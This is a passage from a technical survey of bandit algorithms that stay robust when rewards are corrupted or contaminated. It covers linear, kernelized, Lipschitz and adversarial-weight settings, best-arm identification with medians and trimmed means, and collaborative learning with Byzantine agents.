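LinUCB and its close relative OFUL play the action with the largest value of θ̂·x + β·u(x), where u(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x) measures the uncertainty about x. In the example, u is 0.01 for the first action and 0.45 for the second. On clean data, a multiplier β of order √d is enough. Corruption adds an error to the estimate of θ·x of at most

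u(x) · Σ_i |c_i|·u(x_i).

When λ = 1, no u(x_i) exceeds 1, so the sum is at most C, and the simplest defence is to raise β to order √d + C. The regret bound multiplies β by the total uncertainty of the actions played, which is of order √(dT), so it becomes d√T + C√(dT), up to logarithms. With ten features, a million rounds and C = 100, the two terms are 10,000 and about 316,000.

This bound is poor because it treats every unit of corruption as if it were in a direction the learner had never tried. In arm elimination, the corruption margin after n pulls was C/n. But here u(x) is about 1/√n after n plays of the same action, so the margin is C/√n.

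A regret term of order C√T keeps regret sublinear for any corruption budget C that grows more slowly than √T. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) reports that LinUCB tolerates such budgets, but this depends on the wider confidence radius. With its ordinary radius and orthogonal actions, LinUCB behaves like UCB, which 34 units of corruption were enough to mislead in the two-arm example.

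### Exploring every direction equally

If the set of actions is fixed, the learner can avoid neglecting any direction. Statisticians call a distribution p over actions an optimal design if it minimizes the largest value of xᵀG⁻¹x over all actions x, where G = Σ_x p(x)·x xᵀ. The minimum is always d. For K separate arms, the optimal design is the uniform distribution.

The robust phased elimination of Bogunovic and colleagues builds on such a design. Each phase has a parameter m, which is roughly its length:

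1. Compute a near-optimal design over the surviving actions. It uses at most m₀ = 4d(log log d + 18) of them.
2. Play each action x in the design m·p(x) times, or m/m₀ times if that is more.
3. Average the rewards of each action, and fit θ̂ to these averages.
4. Drop every action whose estimated reward falls short of the best one by more than a margin for noise plus a margin for corruption.
5. Double m, discard the data and repeat.

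The minimum number of plays in step 2 is there for robustness. Without it, the design could give some action only a handful of plays, and the adversary could shift that action's average cheaply. With it, C units of corruption move the average by at most C·m₀/m, and the error in any estimated reward is of order d^(3/2)·C/m. The next phase lasts for order m rounds and loses at most about this much in each, so corruption costs order d^(3/2)·C per phase. With K actions, the total regret is of order

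√(dT log(K/δ)) + d^(3/2)·C·log T,

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The constants matter here, as they did for BARBAR. With ten features, m₀ is about 753, and the corruption margin in the published algorithm is about 13,500·C/m. If the learner allows for C = 133, the margin is still 4.6 at the end of the last phase it can complete within a million rounds. No two mean rewards differ by more than 2, so with uncorrupted rewards the learner drops no actions in that time. An exact optimal design needs at most d(d+1)/2 = 55 actions, which would cut the margin about fourteenfold. The near-optimal design's guaranteed size is smaller only above roughly 155 features.

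*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* also describes a successful attack on robust phased elimination. The attack needs total corruption of order T^(4/5), which is about 63,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants. The version of the algorithm for an unknown corruption budget is guaranteed sublinear regret only when corruption is well below √T, which is 1,000 over the same number of rounds, so the attack doesn't contradict the guarantee.

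### When contexts explore for the learner

A contextual learner can't replay the same few actions for a whole phase, but it may not need to explore deliberately if the contexts vary enough. Bogunovic et al. analyse a greedy learner that fits θ̂ by least squares and always plays the action that looks best. They assume that random variation in the features gives each chosen action a minimum spread λ₀ in every direction. He et al. state this learner's regret as order (√(dT) + C)/λ₀.

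This holds against a strong adversary, and the learner doesn't need to know C. The impossibility result for unknown budgets relies on a learner that rarely plays the arm under attack, whereas here even greedy play keeps collecting data in every direction. The assumption is demanding, however. If feature vectors have length at most 1, λ₀ can't exceed 1/d, so the bound is at best d^(3/2)·√T + dC. A website whose users mostly resemble one another would have a far smaller λ₀, and so a worse bound.

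### Weighting samples by uncertainty

He and colleagues handle arbitrary contexts by changing the regression. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL (for "confidence-weighted"), gives little weight to samples from directions the learner has seldom explored. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute V = λI + Σ_i w_i x_i x_iᵀ and θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ_i w_i x_i r_i.
2. Play the available action with the largest θ̂·x + β·u(x).
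3. Give the new sample the weight w = min{1, α/u(x)}, and keep that weight from then on.

A sample's weight times its uncertainty is therefore at most α, and u(x_i) only falls as more data arrive. The sum that could previously reach C is now Σ_i |c_i|·w_i·u(x_i) ≤ αC. With α = √d/C, this bound is √d, the same order as the effect of noise, so β can stay at order √d.

With d = 10, C = 100 and λ = 1, α is about 0.03. A learner that keeps playing the same action then gives its first sample a weight of about 0.03, and later samples get more weight as uncertainty falls. After n plays the total weight is about (αn/2)², which makes the margin β·u(x) a small multiple of C/n and so restores the rate of arm elimination. After about 2C²/d = 2,000 plays, new samples get full weight, and the margin shrinks like √(d/n), as on clean data.

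The proof that regret is of order d√T + dC is short. Logarithms are omitted.

1. If the true θ lies within the confidence region, optimism limits the regret of each round to 2β·u(x_t).
2. Each sample multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + w_t·u(x_t)². The determinant of a d × d matrix built from T short vectors can't exceed about T^d, so the sum of w_t·u(x_t)² is of order d, counting each term as at most 1.
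3. In rounds with weight 1, the squared uncertainties therefore add up to order d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties themselves add up to at most order √(dT). Multiplying by β gives d√T.
4. In rounds with a smaller weight, w_t·u(x_t) = α, so u(x_t) = w_t·u(x_t)²/α. These uncertainties add up to at most order d/α = √d·C. Multiplying by β gives dC.

With ten features, a million rounds and C = 100, corruption now adds 1,000 to the bound instead of 316,000. The corruption term exceeds the clean term only when C is greater than √T.

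When the best available action always beats the others by at least Δ, the regret is also of order d²/Δ + dC. He and colleagues compare this with an earlier bound by Li and colleagues for linear bandits, d⁶/Δ² + d^(5/2)·C/Δ. With ten features and a gap of 0.1, the terms without C are 1,000 and 100 million. Robust VOFUL, an earlier contextual method by Wei and colleagues, also has an additive bound, but its term without C is d^(9/2)·√T. With ten features, that bound is uninformative until a billion rounds have passed. The method also can't be computed efficiently, because it has to search a complicated confidence set.

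CW-OFUL needs a value for the corruption budget C. Setting it to √T keeps the regret at order d√T for all true budgets up to √T, which is the largest range possible when the amount of strong corruption is unknown.

The factor d in dC is unavoidable against a strong adversary. Bogunovic and colleagues prove this with d actions, which Di and Gu describe as orthogonal. When actions are orthogonal, a reward for one gives no information about the others. The learner therefore faces an ordinary d-armed bandit, and the KC lower bound applies with K = d.

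### What a weak adversary costs

Against a weak adversary, the best corruption term for a fixed set of actions is √d·C_inf. Liu and colleagues achieve this by slightly changing phased elimination. In each round, the learner draws an action independently from the optimal design, instead of playing each action a set number of times. It estimates θ as (mG)⁻¹ Σ_t x_t r_t, where m is now the exact length of the phase.

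One unit of corruption on the drawn action x shifts the estimated reward of another action b by bᵀG⁻¹x / m. The factor bᵀG⁻¹x can be as large as d, but its root mean square under the design is at most √d. A strong adversary can wait for a draw with a large factor, so its total effect can reach dC/m. A weak adversary must choose its corruption before the draw, so the average size of the factor limits its total effect to √d·C_inf/m.

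With orthogonal actions, the factor is d when the learner draws b, which happens with probability 1/d, and 0 otherwise. A strong adversary therefore gets d per unit of corruption, while a weak one gets only 1 on average. The weak adversary does better when many actions all overlap slightly. If d = 100 and every feature is 1/10 or −1/10, the factor for a typical pair of actions has magnitude about 10 and can have either sign. An adversary that matches its changes to those signs gets about √d = 10 per unit. Lattimore and colleagues proved in 2020 that a loss of this order is unavoidable in misspecified linear models.

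The random draws are essential. Liu and colleagues argue that deterministic algorithms gain nothing from facing a weak adversary. This applies to CW-OFUL, and also to robust phased elimination if it plays its actions in a predictable order, so corruption can add dC_inf to the regret of either algorithm. The learner also has to choose between the two guarantees, because the elimination margin includes either √d·C_inf or dC.

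The optimal regret rate for contextual bandits against a weak adversary is unknown. CW-OFUL has a corruption term of dC_inf, while the lower bound is √d·C_inf, so the two differ by a factor of ten with 100 features. Sampling from a design requires the set of actions to stay the same for a whole phase, but in contextual bandits it can change every round. Liu and colleagues listed the gap as open in 2024, and in October 2026 Di and Gu still left extending their method to changing action sets for future work.

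Deterministic algorithms can have a factor of √d instead of d on the corruption term if corruption is measured differently. Methods by Foster and colleagues (2020) and Takemura and colleagues (2021) achieve regret of d√T + √d·C_sq, where C_sq is T times the root mean square of the changes. Whether √d·C_sq is smaller than CW-OFUL's dC depends on how the corruption is spread across rounds. With 100 features and a million rounds, 100 changes of size 1 give dC = 10,000 and √d·C_sq = 100,000, while a constant error of 0.001 in every round gives dC = 100,000 and √d·C_sq = 10,000. CW-OFUL is therefore a poor choice for a model that is slightly wrong everywhere. He and colleagues left open whether one algorithm could achieve the best rate in both cases.

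Liu and colleagues also improve the result for models whose error at each action is at most ρ times that action's gap. In linear bandits, their general reduction works for ρ up to order 1/(d log T). A specialized algorithm works for ρ up to order 1/√d, with regret still of order d√T. They prove that sublinear regret is impossible once ρ exceeds order 1/√d by more than a logarithmic factor.

### When the weights change too

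In an adversarial linear bandit, an opponent chooses a new weight vector θ_t in every round. A separate adversary may also corrupt the observed rewards. We can't simply treat these corruptions as part of θ_t, because they need not be linear in the features and a strong adversary chooses them after seeing the action.

Algorithms for this problem divide observed rewards by small probabilities, as Exp3 does. Liu and colleagues proved a regret bound of d√T + √d·C_inf against a weak adversary, which matches the bound for fixed weights. Against a strong adversary they proved √(d³T) + dC and asked whether the extra √d in the first term was necessary. Di and Gu's October 2026 paper showed that it isn't. Their algorithm, CRW-FTRL, has regret of order √(dT log K) + dC with K actions, and d√T + dC for general action sets. Two language models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed the core of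 the algorithm and the main proof strategy.

CRW-FTRL gives each action i a radius r_i that is at least 1 and never shrinks. When the learner draws action j with reward y, it estimates the reward of action i as y·k(i, j), with

k(i, j) = x_iᵀG⁻¹x_j / r_j, where G = Σ_l (p_l/r_l)·x_l x_lᵀ

and p_l is the probability of drawing action l. Without corruption, this estimate is correct on average. The algorithm keeps the radii large enough that x_iᵀG⁻¹x_i ≤ r_i² for every action, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |k(i, j)| ≤ r_i. So a unit of corruption moves the estimate for action i by at most r_i, whichever action the learner drew. (The full algorithm adds a correction that raises this to 3r_i.)

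Over the whole game, corruption can lower the estimated total reward of action i by at most 3C times its final radius. The algorithm offsets this with a bonus proportional to the action's radius r_i. Bonuses add regret by drawing the learner towards uncertain actions, but an action's radius grows only when the probability of choosing it is small. Di and Gu set all the radii using a single matrix and use its determinant to bound the total added regret by order dC, up to logarithmic factors.

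With orthogonal actions, the condition on the radii reduces to r_i ≥ 1/p_i, so an action's radius is roughly the inverse of the lowest probability it has had. ExpRb, the algorithm for adversarial K-armed bandits, adds bonuses that total about C divided by the same probability. CRW-FTRL extends this idea to actions that share information.

The result settles the rate but doesn't provide a practical algorithm. The learner has to replace a continuous set of actions with a fine grid, and Di and Gu's grid can have about 10⁶³ points in ten dimensions over a million rounds. Even with a small finite set, the learner has to solve a difficult joint optimization over probabilities and radii in every round. The bound also has large constants. With ten features, 100 actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, it is about 1.9 million without corruption, and each unit of C adds about 1,100, while regret can't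 exceed 2 million. Liu and colleagues have a polynomial-time algorithm for strong corruption, but its regret is of order d³√T + d^(5/2)·C.

The table lists the corruption terms for the linear models, without logarithms. In every row the clean term is d√T.

| Model | Strong adversary | Weak adversary, achieved | Weak adversary, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions, fixed θ | dC | √d·C_inf | √d·C_inf |
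| Changing actions, fixed θ | dC | dC_inf | √d·C_inf |
| Fixed actions, adversarial θ_t | dC, not efficiently | √d·C_inf | √d·C_inf |

### Smooth rewards without a linear model

Tuning a robot or a chemical process means searching a continuous space in which the reward is not linear in any known features. Gaussian-process bandits, also called kernelized bandits, assume that nearby points have similar rewards. A function called the kernel specifies how closely the rewards at any two points are related. The learner can then estimate the reward at every point, and the uncertainty of that estimate, using formulas much like those of ridge regression.

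The maximum information gain γ_T replaces the dimension. It is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + M/λ) over all choices of T points, where M is the matrix of their pairwise kernel values. For a linear kernel, γ_T is of order d log T. For very smooth functions, it grows polylogarithmically in T, with an exponent on the logarithm that rises with the dimension of the space. For rougher functions, it grows like a power of T.

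In 2020, Bogunovic and co-authors widened the confidence radius in this setting by order C and obtained a corruption term of C√(Tγ_T), the same multiplicative form as for widened LinUCB. *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) reduced this term to C·γ_T^(3/2) for a strong adversary and a known budget, which is an improvement whenever γ_T is below √T. With γ_T = 20, C = 100 and a million rounds, the term falls from about 447,000 to about 8,900.

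As in the linear case, the learner must play a small number of points often enough that corruption has little effect on their average rewards. It plans each phase by repeatedly selecting the point with the greatest uncertainty, but updates the uncertainties only after the determinant of I + M/λ has grown by a constant factor. Since the logarithm of that determinant can't exceed 2γ_T, a phase contains at most order γ_T distinct points. The learner plays each of them for at least a fraction of order 1/γ_T of the phase and uses the average rewards. For a linear kernel, the resulting bound matches the d^(3/2)·C term of robust phased elimination up to logarithmic factors. Bogunovic and colleagues show that the bound is close to optimal for the squared-exponential kernel, a standard choice for very smooth functions. In simulations of a robot pushing task, the two most effective attacks worsened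 the performance of the standard method, GP-UCB, while their algorithm continued to perform well.

In this setting, regret can stay sublinear against a much weaker adversary even when total corruption is linear in T. The same paper describes work by Kirschner and Krause in which the adversary may shift the reward by up to a constant in every round, but the shift cannot depend on the learner's action. The learner can compare two points by tossing a coin to choose between them and counting the reward as positive for one and negative for the other. A shift common to both then cancels on average.

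Lipschitz bandits assume even less. The reward may be any function on the unit cube in d dimensions whose value changes by no more than the distance between two points. The rates follow from results for separate arms. Divide the cube into K = w^(−d) cells of width w and treat the centre of each cell as an arm. The best centre loses at most order w per round, so with a known budget and a strong adversary, the regret is of order

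wT + √(KT) + KC.

The best choice of w gives T^((d+1)/(d+2)) + C^(1/(d+1))·T^(d/(d+1)), up to logarithms.

The corruption term here can't be improved. Suppose the reward is flat except for a bump of height about w in one cell. Hiding the bump uses w of the adversary's corruption budget per visit, so a budget of C lasts for C/w visits. The learner needs order KC/w rounds to visit each of the K cells that often. With w = (C/T)^(1/(d+1)), this takes about T rounds, and the regret is of order wT.

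A weak adversary does far less damage. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial bandit algorithms achieve regret of √(KT) + C_inf with K arms, and on the same cells this becomes T^((d+1)/(d+2)) + C_inf. In one dimension, with a million rounds and a corruption budget of 100, the regret without corruption is 10,000, ignoring constants. A strong adversary adds 10,000 to this, while a weak one adds only 100.

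### Other kinds of feedback

Uncertainty weighting also works in several other models, because its limit on the effect of corruption depends only on the features and weights. In a generalized linear bandit, the mean reward is an increasing function of θ·x, such as the logistic function for the probability of a click. If the learner fits θ by weighted maximum likelihood, the effect of corruption is at most αC divided by the function's smallest slope. At click rates near 1 percent, the logistic slope is about 0.01, so the bound can be 100 times larger than in the linear case.

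In a dueling bandit, the learner offers two actions and learns only which one the user preferred. The adversary can reverse the answer, and C counts the reversals. If preferences follow a logistic model, the problem is a generalized linear bandit that uses the difference between the two actions' feature vectors. Di and Gu report that papers from 2025 extended uncertainty weighting to dueling bandits and to bounds that improve when the noise has low variance.

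Heavy-tailed noise makes least squares unreliable even without an adversary, since a single uncorrupted reward can be very large. A common remedy is to clip rewards at a threshold. Clipping never increases the difference between two numbers, so it can't enlarge a corruption. But it biases the uncorrupted rewards, so to keep improving its estimates, the learner has to raise the threshold as it collects more data.

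## Identifying the best arm from contaminated samples

Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2020), in *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking*, consider a company that can run 1,000 tests on ten vaccine designs. It doesn't mind how many tests go to poor designs, as long as it picks a good one at the end. Researchers call this problem pure exploration, or best-arm identification. The learner pulls arms, then names the one it thinks is best. In the fixed-budget version, it gets T pulls and tries to minimize its probability of error. In the fixed-confidence version, it must keep that probability below a chosen δ and tries to use as few pulls as possible.

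Low-regret algorithms are poorly suited to identifying the best arm because they pull a bad arm only about log T times, so the chance of misjudging it falls like a power of 1/T. Dividing the pulls evenly makes the error probability p fall exponentially in T. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2026) therefore measures success by the limit of log(1/p)/T.

A fixed corruption budget matters less as the learner collects more uncorrupted rewards. The effect of contamination doesn't diminish in this way, because a fraction ε of the rewards is corrupted however long the learner samples.

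### A bias that more samples cannot remove

Suppose two arms pay 0 or 1, with means 0.6 and 0.5. An adversary replaces each reward with probability ε, independently of its true value, and chooses the replacement. An arm with true mean p can then have any observed mean from (1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε. Even with unlimited data, the learner can only narrow p down to an interval of width ε/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.02, the better arm's observed mean is at least 0.588 and the worse arm's is at most 0.51. The gap can shrink to 0.078, but comparing averages still identifies the better arm given enough pulls. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error probability after n pulls of each arm is at most exp(−n × gap²), so about 490 pulls per arm are enough for an error rate of 5 percent, compared with 300 without contamination.

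With ε = 0.1, the two ranges are 0.54 to 0.64 and 0.45 to 0.55, which overlap. If the adversary's replacements pay 1 with probability 0.05 on the better arm and 0.95 on the worse one, both arms pay 1 with probability 0.545. The data then look the same whichever arm is better, so no learner can do better than guessing at random. The adversary can also make the worse arm look better by 0.01, and a learner that compares averages then becomes more likely to choose the worse arm as it samples more.

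The arms become indistinguishable when (1 − ε)·0.1 = ε, which gives ε = 1/11, or about 0.091. Just below that value, identification is possible but very slow.

| ε | Smallest observed gap | Pulls per arm for 5 percent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 300 |
| 0.02 | 0.078 | 490 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 1,480 |
| 0.09 | 0.001 | 3 million |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | Impossible |

In general, let U(a) be the unavoidable bias, the distance by which contamination can mislead a learner with unlimited samples about arm a. The effective gap is the part of the true gap that remains identifiable in the worst case:

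Δ̃(a) = Δ(a) − U(a*) − U(a),

where a* is the best arm. In the example, U is ε/(2(1 − ε)) for each arm, so the effective gap is 0.080 at ε = 0.02 and −0.011 at ε = 0.1. (The observed gaps in the table are 1 − ε times the effective gaps.) A similar quantity appears in regret minimization. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022) derives lower bounds in which (1 − ε)Δ − 2εσ replaces the gap, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, this is again 0.078.

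A malicious adversary does more damage because it can choose to replace only 1s on the better arm and only 0s on the worse one, which reduces the observed gap to 0.1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.02, the learner needs about 830 pulls per arm, and at ε = 0.05 the arms become indistinguishable.

### Replacing means with medians

Bounded rewards limit how far a false reward can move an average. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that, without a bound, one sufficiently extreme value can ruin the mean but hardly moves the median.

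Altschuler, Brunel and Malek therefore look for the arm with the highest median in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*. One of their examples is a salary survey in which some people lie, convert currencies wrongly or report yearly pay as monthly. If salaries range from zero to a million dollars, false answers from a tenth of respondents can move the mean by about $100,000. The median can move only as far as the 44th or 56th percentile of honest salaries. If those salaries follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $20,000, the median moves by at most about $2,800.

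To raise the median as far as possible, the adversary makes every false value enormous. The honest values, a fraction 1 − ε of the data, then make up the whole lower half, so the observed median is their 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantile. This attack requires no knowledge of the data, which is why a prescient adversary causes no more bias than an oblivious one. A malicious adversary can also remove values from the lower half, which pushes the median to the 1/2 + ε quantile. In the salary example, that is the 60th percentile, about $5,100 above the true median.

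The median is hard to estimate if few honest rewards fall near it. Altschuler and colleagues assume that the cumulative distribution rises steadily for at least a fraction t̄ of the probability on either side of the median. This excludes rewards that can only be 0 or 1, for which arms with means 0.7 and 0.6 would both have median 1. Under this assumption, U is of order ε, and the remaining error after n samples shrinks like √(log(1/δ)/n).

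Their main algorithm is arm elimination with medians in place of averages. It starts by pulling every arm enough times for the median's error bound to hold. Its margin covers only random error and contains no allowance for contamination, unlike the C/n that protected elimination against a known budget. If every effective gap is positive, the biases can't reverse the order of the best arm and any other, so allowing for random error is enough. The learner needs to know only an upper bound on ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, it finds the best arm after a number of pulls of order

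Σ_a (1/Δ̃(a)² + N) · log(K/(δ·Δ̃(a))),

up to further logarithms, where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms and N = 2/(t̄ − ε/(2(1 − ε)))² covers the initial pulls. With t̄ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, N is about 53. (For a malicious adversary, ε replaces ε/(2(1 − ε)) in N.) The paper also constructs problems in which every algorithm needs at least order Σ log(1/δ)/Δ̃(a)² pulls, so the effective gap plays the same role here as the ordinary gap does with honest rewards.

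Some faster elimination methods don't carry over to contaminated samples. These methods allow the best arm to be eliminated if a nearly equal one survives, because the small losses from successive rounds add up to a small total. Under contamination, each time a worse arm replaces the best remaining one, the undetected loss can be as large as 2U, and several such losses in a row can leave the learner with a clearly inferior arm.

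### Trimming the mean

Medians and means can differ greatly when rewards are skewed. In *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, Mukherjee, Tajer, Chen and Das keep the usual goal of finding the arm with the highest mean. They assume that the adversary is oblivious and that the honest rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with scale σ. They estimate each arm's mean with a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed fraction of the lowest and highest rewards and averages the rest.

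Trimming removes extreme rewards but leaves plausible ones. The top fraction ε of uncorrupted rewards can lie around σ√(log(1/ε)) above the mean, so an adversary can place corrupted rewards there undetected and shift the average by about ε times that distance. No estimator can avoid a bias of this order. If the uncorrupted rewards are known only to have finite variance, the bias can reach order σ√ε, matching the order of the trimmed-mean bound in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025).

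The next table compares these biases, ignoring constants.

| Honest rewards | Estimator | Bias | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards between 0 and 1 | Mean | ε | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Normal | Median | σε | 0.02σ | 0.1σ |
| Tails no heavier than normal | Trimmed mean | σε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.04σ | 0.15σ |
| Finite variance | Trimmed mean | σ√ε | 0.14σ | 0.32σ |

In their theorem, Mukherjee and colleagues trim ε/2 from each end, which is too little in the worst case. If all the false rewards are enormous and positive, half of them remain after trimming and can move the average by any amount, so the stated error bound fails. Trimming slightly more than ε from each end fixes this without changing the order of the bias. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) instead uses half of the samples to set lower and upper cutoffs, then clips the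 other half to those cutoffs and averages it.

Mukherjee and colleagues use the trimmed mean in two algorithms. One is successive elimination, as above. The other, a gap-based method, compares the current leader with the rival whose confidence interval overlaps the leader's most, and pulls whichever of the two has the wider interval. It stops when the overlap disappears. As δ approaches 0, its expected number of pulls is at most about

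max{8K/ε², 64H} · log(1/δ), where H = Σ_a 2σ²/Δ̃(a)²

and the best arm counts with the smallest effective gap. Every algorithm needs at least H·log(1/δ) in this limit.

The 8K/ε² term, which grows as contamination falls, comes from the minimum number of pulls the algorithm makes to locate the tails accurately. With two arms, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this minimum is about 120,000 pulls in total, whereas comparing plain averages took fewer than 1,000 in the example with rewards of 0 or 1. Since ε only has to be an upper bound on the contamination, the learner can set it to 0.05 and reduce the minimum to about 19,000, but it then trims more than it needs to, which increases the bias.

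In the paper's simulations, a tenth of the rewards came from a uniform distribution with a random mean, chosen so that the best arm stayed the same. With four normal arms whose means were 2.5, 2.3, 2 and 0.6, the gap-based method needed the fewest samples. Elimination with medians did slightly better than elimination with trimmed means, as the theory predicts for normal rewards. The gap-based method also did best on ratings of four captions from the *New Yorker* cartoon contest and on four candidate cancer drugs. These results depended on confidence intervals narrower than the proof supports. With the proven intervals, trimmed-mean elimination did better than the gap-based method.

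The simulated adversary was also mild. If the four normal arms have unit variance, an adversary with ε = 0.1 can make the top two look identical.

The choice between mean and median mattered in a test with two skewed arms. Their rewards were log-normal, with means of about 4.5 and 5.9 but medians of 2.7 and 2.9. Trimmed means did better than medians, although log-normal tails are too heavy for the theorem to apply.

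### A fixed number of pulls

Zhong and colleagues study the fixed-budget version with a weak adversary that can spend C_inf in total on rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, PSS(u), doesn't need to know C_inf:

1. Divide the T rounds into M phases of equal length, where M is log K to base u, rounded up.
2. In each round, pull one of the surviving arms uniformly at random.
3. At the end of phase m, estimate each surviving arm's mean from that phase's rewards alone, and keep the best K/u^m arms, rounded up.
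4. Name the arm that survives the last phase.

The chosen arm's gap is at most 8M·C_inf/T, except with probability at most

4M(K − 1)·exp(−⌊T/M⌋ / (192·H_u)), where H_u = max_{i≥2} min{u·i, K}/Δ_i²

and Δ_i is the gap of the i-th best arm. If the second-best arm has gap Δ, the algorithm therefore finds the best arm with high probability whenever C_inf/T is below Δ/(8M). A larger u means fewer phases and more tolerance of corruption, but a slower decline in the error probability. With 32 arms, PSS(2) tolerates Δ/40 per round and PSS(32) tolerates Δ/8.

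Zhong and colleagues also prove that reliable identification is impossible once C_inf/T exceeds 2Δ. They compare two problems with different best arms. In one, the adversary lowers the best arm's mean by 2Δ, which makes its rewards look exactly like those in the other problem. The learner gives the same answer in both, so it is wrong in at least one.

With two arms whose means are 0.6 and 0.5, an adversary can prevent identification with less corruption than in the theorem. It swaps the two rewards in a sixth of the rounds where the better arm gives 1 and the worse arm gives 0. This changes 5 percent of all rounds, and both arms then give 1 with probability 0.55. Identification is therefore impossible once C_inf/T exceeds about 0.05, compared with 0.2 in the theorem, while PSS(2) is guaranteed to work below 0.0125. However, the constants in the PSS(2) bound are so large that it reaches a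 5 percent error only after about 168,000 rounds, while comparing averages of uncorrupted rewards takes about 600.

Random pulls help protect against corruption here, as they did for regret. Sequential halving, the deterministic counterpart of PSS(2), pulls each surviving arm on a known schedule. An adversary can therefore concentrate its corruption on the rounds in which the learner pulls the best arm, and a budget slightly above 2Δ/(K log₂ K) per round is enough to make sequential halving fail at least half the time in long games.

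Zhong and colleagues tested this with 32 arms and 2,000 rounds. The best arm had a mean of 0.4, one arm had a mean of 0.333 and the rest had a mean of 0.2. PSS(2) found the best arm in 76 of 100 runs, sequential halving in 42 and uniform pulling in 12. When the best arm had a mean of 0.5 and the second-best 0.4, the three methods found the best arm in 91, 64 and 13 runs, respectively.

The paper's formula gives a budget of only 2.5 units in the first of these tests, enough to change two rewards. Sequential halving pulls each arm about 12 times in its first phase, so two well-placed changes substantially distort an arm's average. PSS(2) initially pulls the best arm in one round out of 32, so the two changes probably didn't affect its samples in most runs. The result for uniform pulling is harder to explain, because two changes among 62 pulls lower an arm's average by only about 0.03, half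 the gap to the second-best arm.

A longer, more convincing test used a corruption budget of Δ/8 per round, five times what the theorem allows for PSS(2) with 32 arms. As T grew, the success rate of PSS(2) rose towards 100 percent, while that of sequential halving fell towards zero.

### Recent work on pure exploration

If an adversary controls every reward, the goal is to identify the arm with the highest total reward. *Best of both worlds* (2026), first presented at a conference in 2018, shows that pulling arms uniformly at random is close to optimal in this setting. It also proves that, in general, no learner can achieve the best error rates for both stochastic and adversarial rewards. In regret minimization, by contrast, Tsallis-INF achieves the best regret rates for both, up to constants.

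Two recent papers address related problems. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* (2026) allows rewards to change over time and gives a fixed-budget lower bound that depends on the set of arms. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) relates the fixed-budget and fixed-confidence versions of the problem up to logarithmic factors, but only for uncorrupted rewards.

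*Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) studies a learner that starts with historical records whose means may differ from the current ones. Accurate records reduce the number of new samples it needs. If the records are misleading, it should discard them and need at most a constant factor more samples than the best method without records. This is possible because the learner can use clean new samples to detect bias in the records, whereas under contamination it has no clean set of samples to compare against.

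## Many learners, some of them dishonest

In this setting, M agents, such as a team of robots or the users of a restaurant review site, face the same bandit and share their findings through a server or a network. A fraction ε of them may report anything in every round. Computer scientists call these agents Byzantine, after a thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. The honest agents' own rewards are uncorrupted, so each can always ignore the others and learn alone.

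*Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for linear bandits with a central server. An honest agent that learns alone has regret of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. If all M agents are honest and share their data, each has regret of only √(dT/M). Dishonest agents can lie by any amount in every round, with no limit on the total corruption. An adversary that corrupted every learner's rewards this way would force linear regret, but here the server receives some clean data in every round, although it cannot identify which data are clean.

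### Why the median works

Suppose 100 agents each pull two arms, with means 0.6 and 0.5, 100 times per arm and report the average reward of each. Ten of the agents are dishonest and report 0 for the better arm and 1 for the worse one. The mean of the reports is 0.54 for the better arm and 0.55 for the worse, so a server that uses the mean picks the wrong arm. The medians are about 0.59 and 0.51, which are in the right order.

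As in the salary survey, lies from a tenth of the group shift the median by only about six percentiles, but here the honest values also get closer together with more data. Their standard deviation is about 0.05 after 100 pulls of each arm. After 10,000 pulls, the lies shift the median by less than 0.001, while the error in the mean of the reports is as large as before.

If each agent pulls an arm n times and the noise has standard deviation σ, the median's error is about

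1.25 · (σ/√n) · (ε + 1/√M)

for small ε. The first term in the last bracket comes from the lies and the second from chance. The averaging has to come before the median. If the server took the median of the M rewards in each round, the dishonest agents could shift every one of those medians by order εσ in the same direction, and averaging over rounds wouldn't remove the bias.

Mitra and colleagues build this idea into phased elimination:

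1. The server computes a near-optimal design over the surviving actions and divides the plays equally among the agents.
2. Each agent fits an estimate θ̂_i to its own rewards and sends it to the server.
3. For each surviving action x, the server takes the median of θ̂_i·x over all agents.
4. It drops every action whose median falls short of the best one by more than a margin of order (ε + 1/√M)·√(d/n), where n is the number of plays per agent in the phase.

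The server needs to know ε, which must be below 1/2. The actions that survive a phase lose at most about the margin per round, and the next phase lasts for order n rounds, so it costs each honest agent order (ε + 1/√M)·√(dn). The phases grow geometrically, so the last one dominates, and the total regret per honest agent is of order

(ε + 1/√M)·√(dT).

The table shows this as a fraction of what the agent would lose alone, without constants or logarithms.

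| Agents | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Beyond about 1/ε² agents, recruiting more of them hardly helps.

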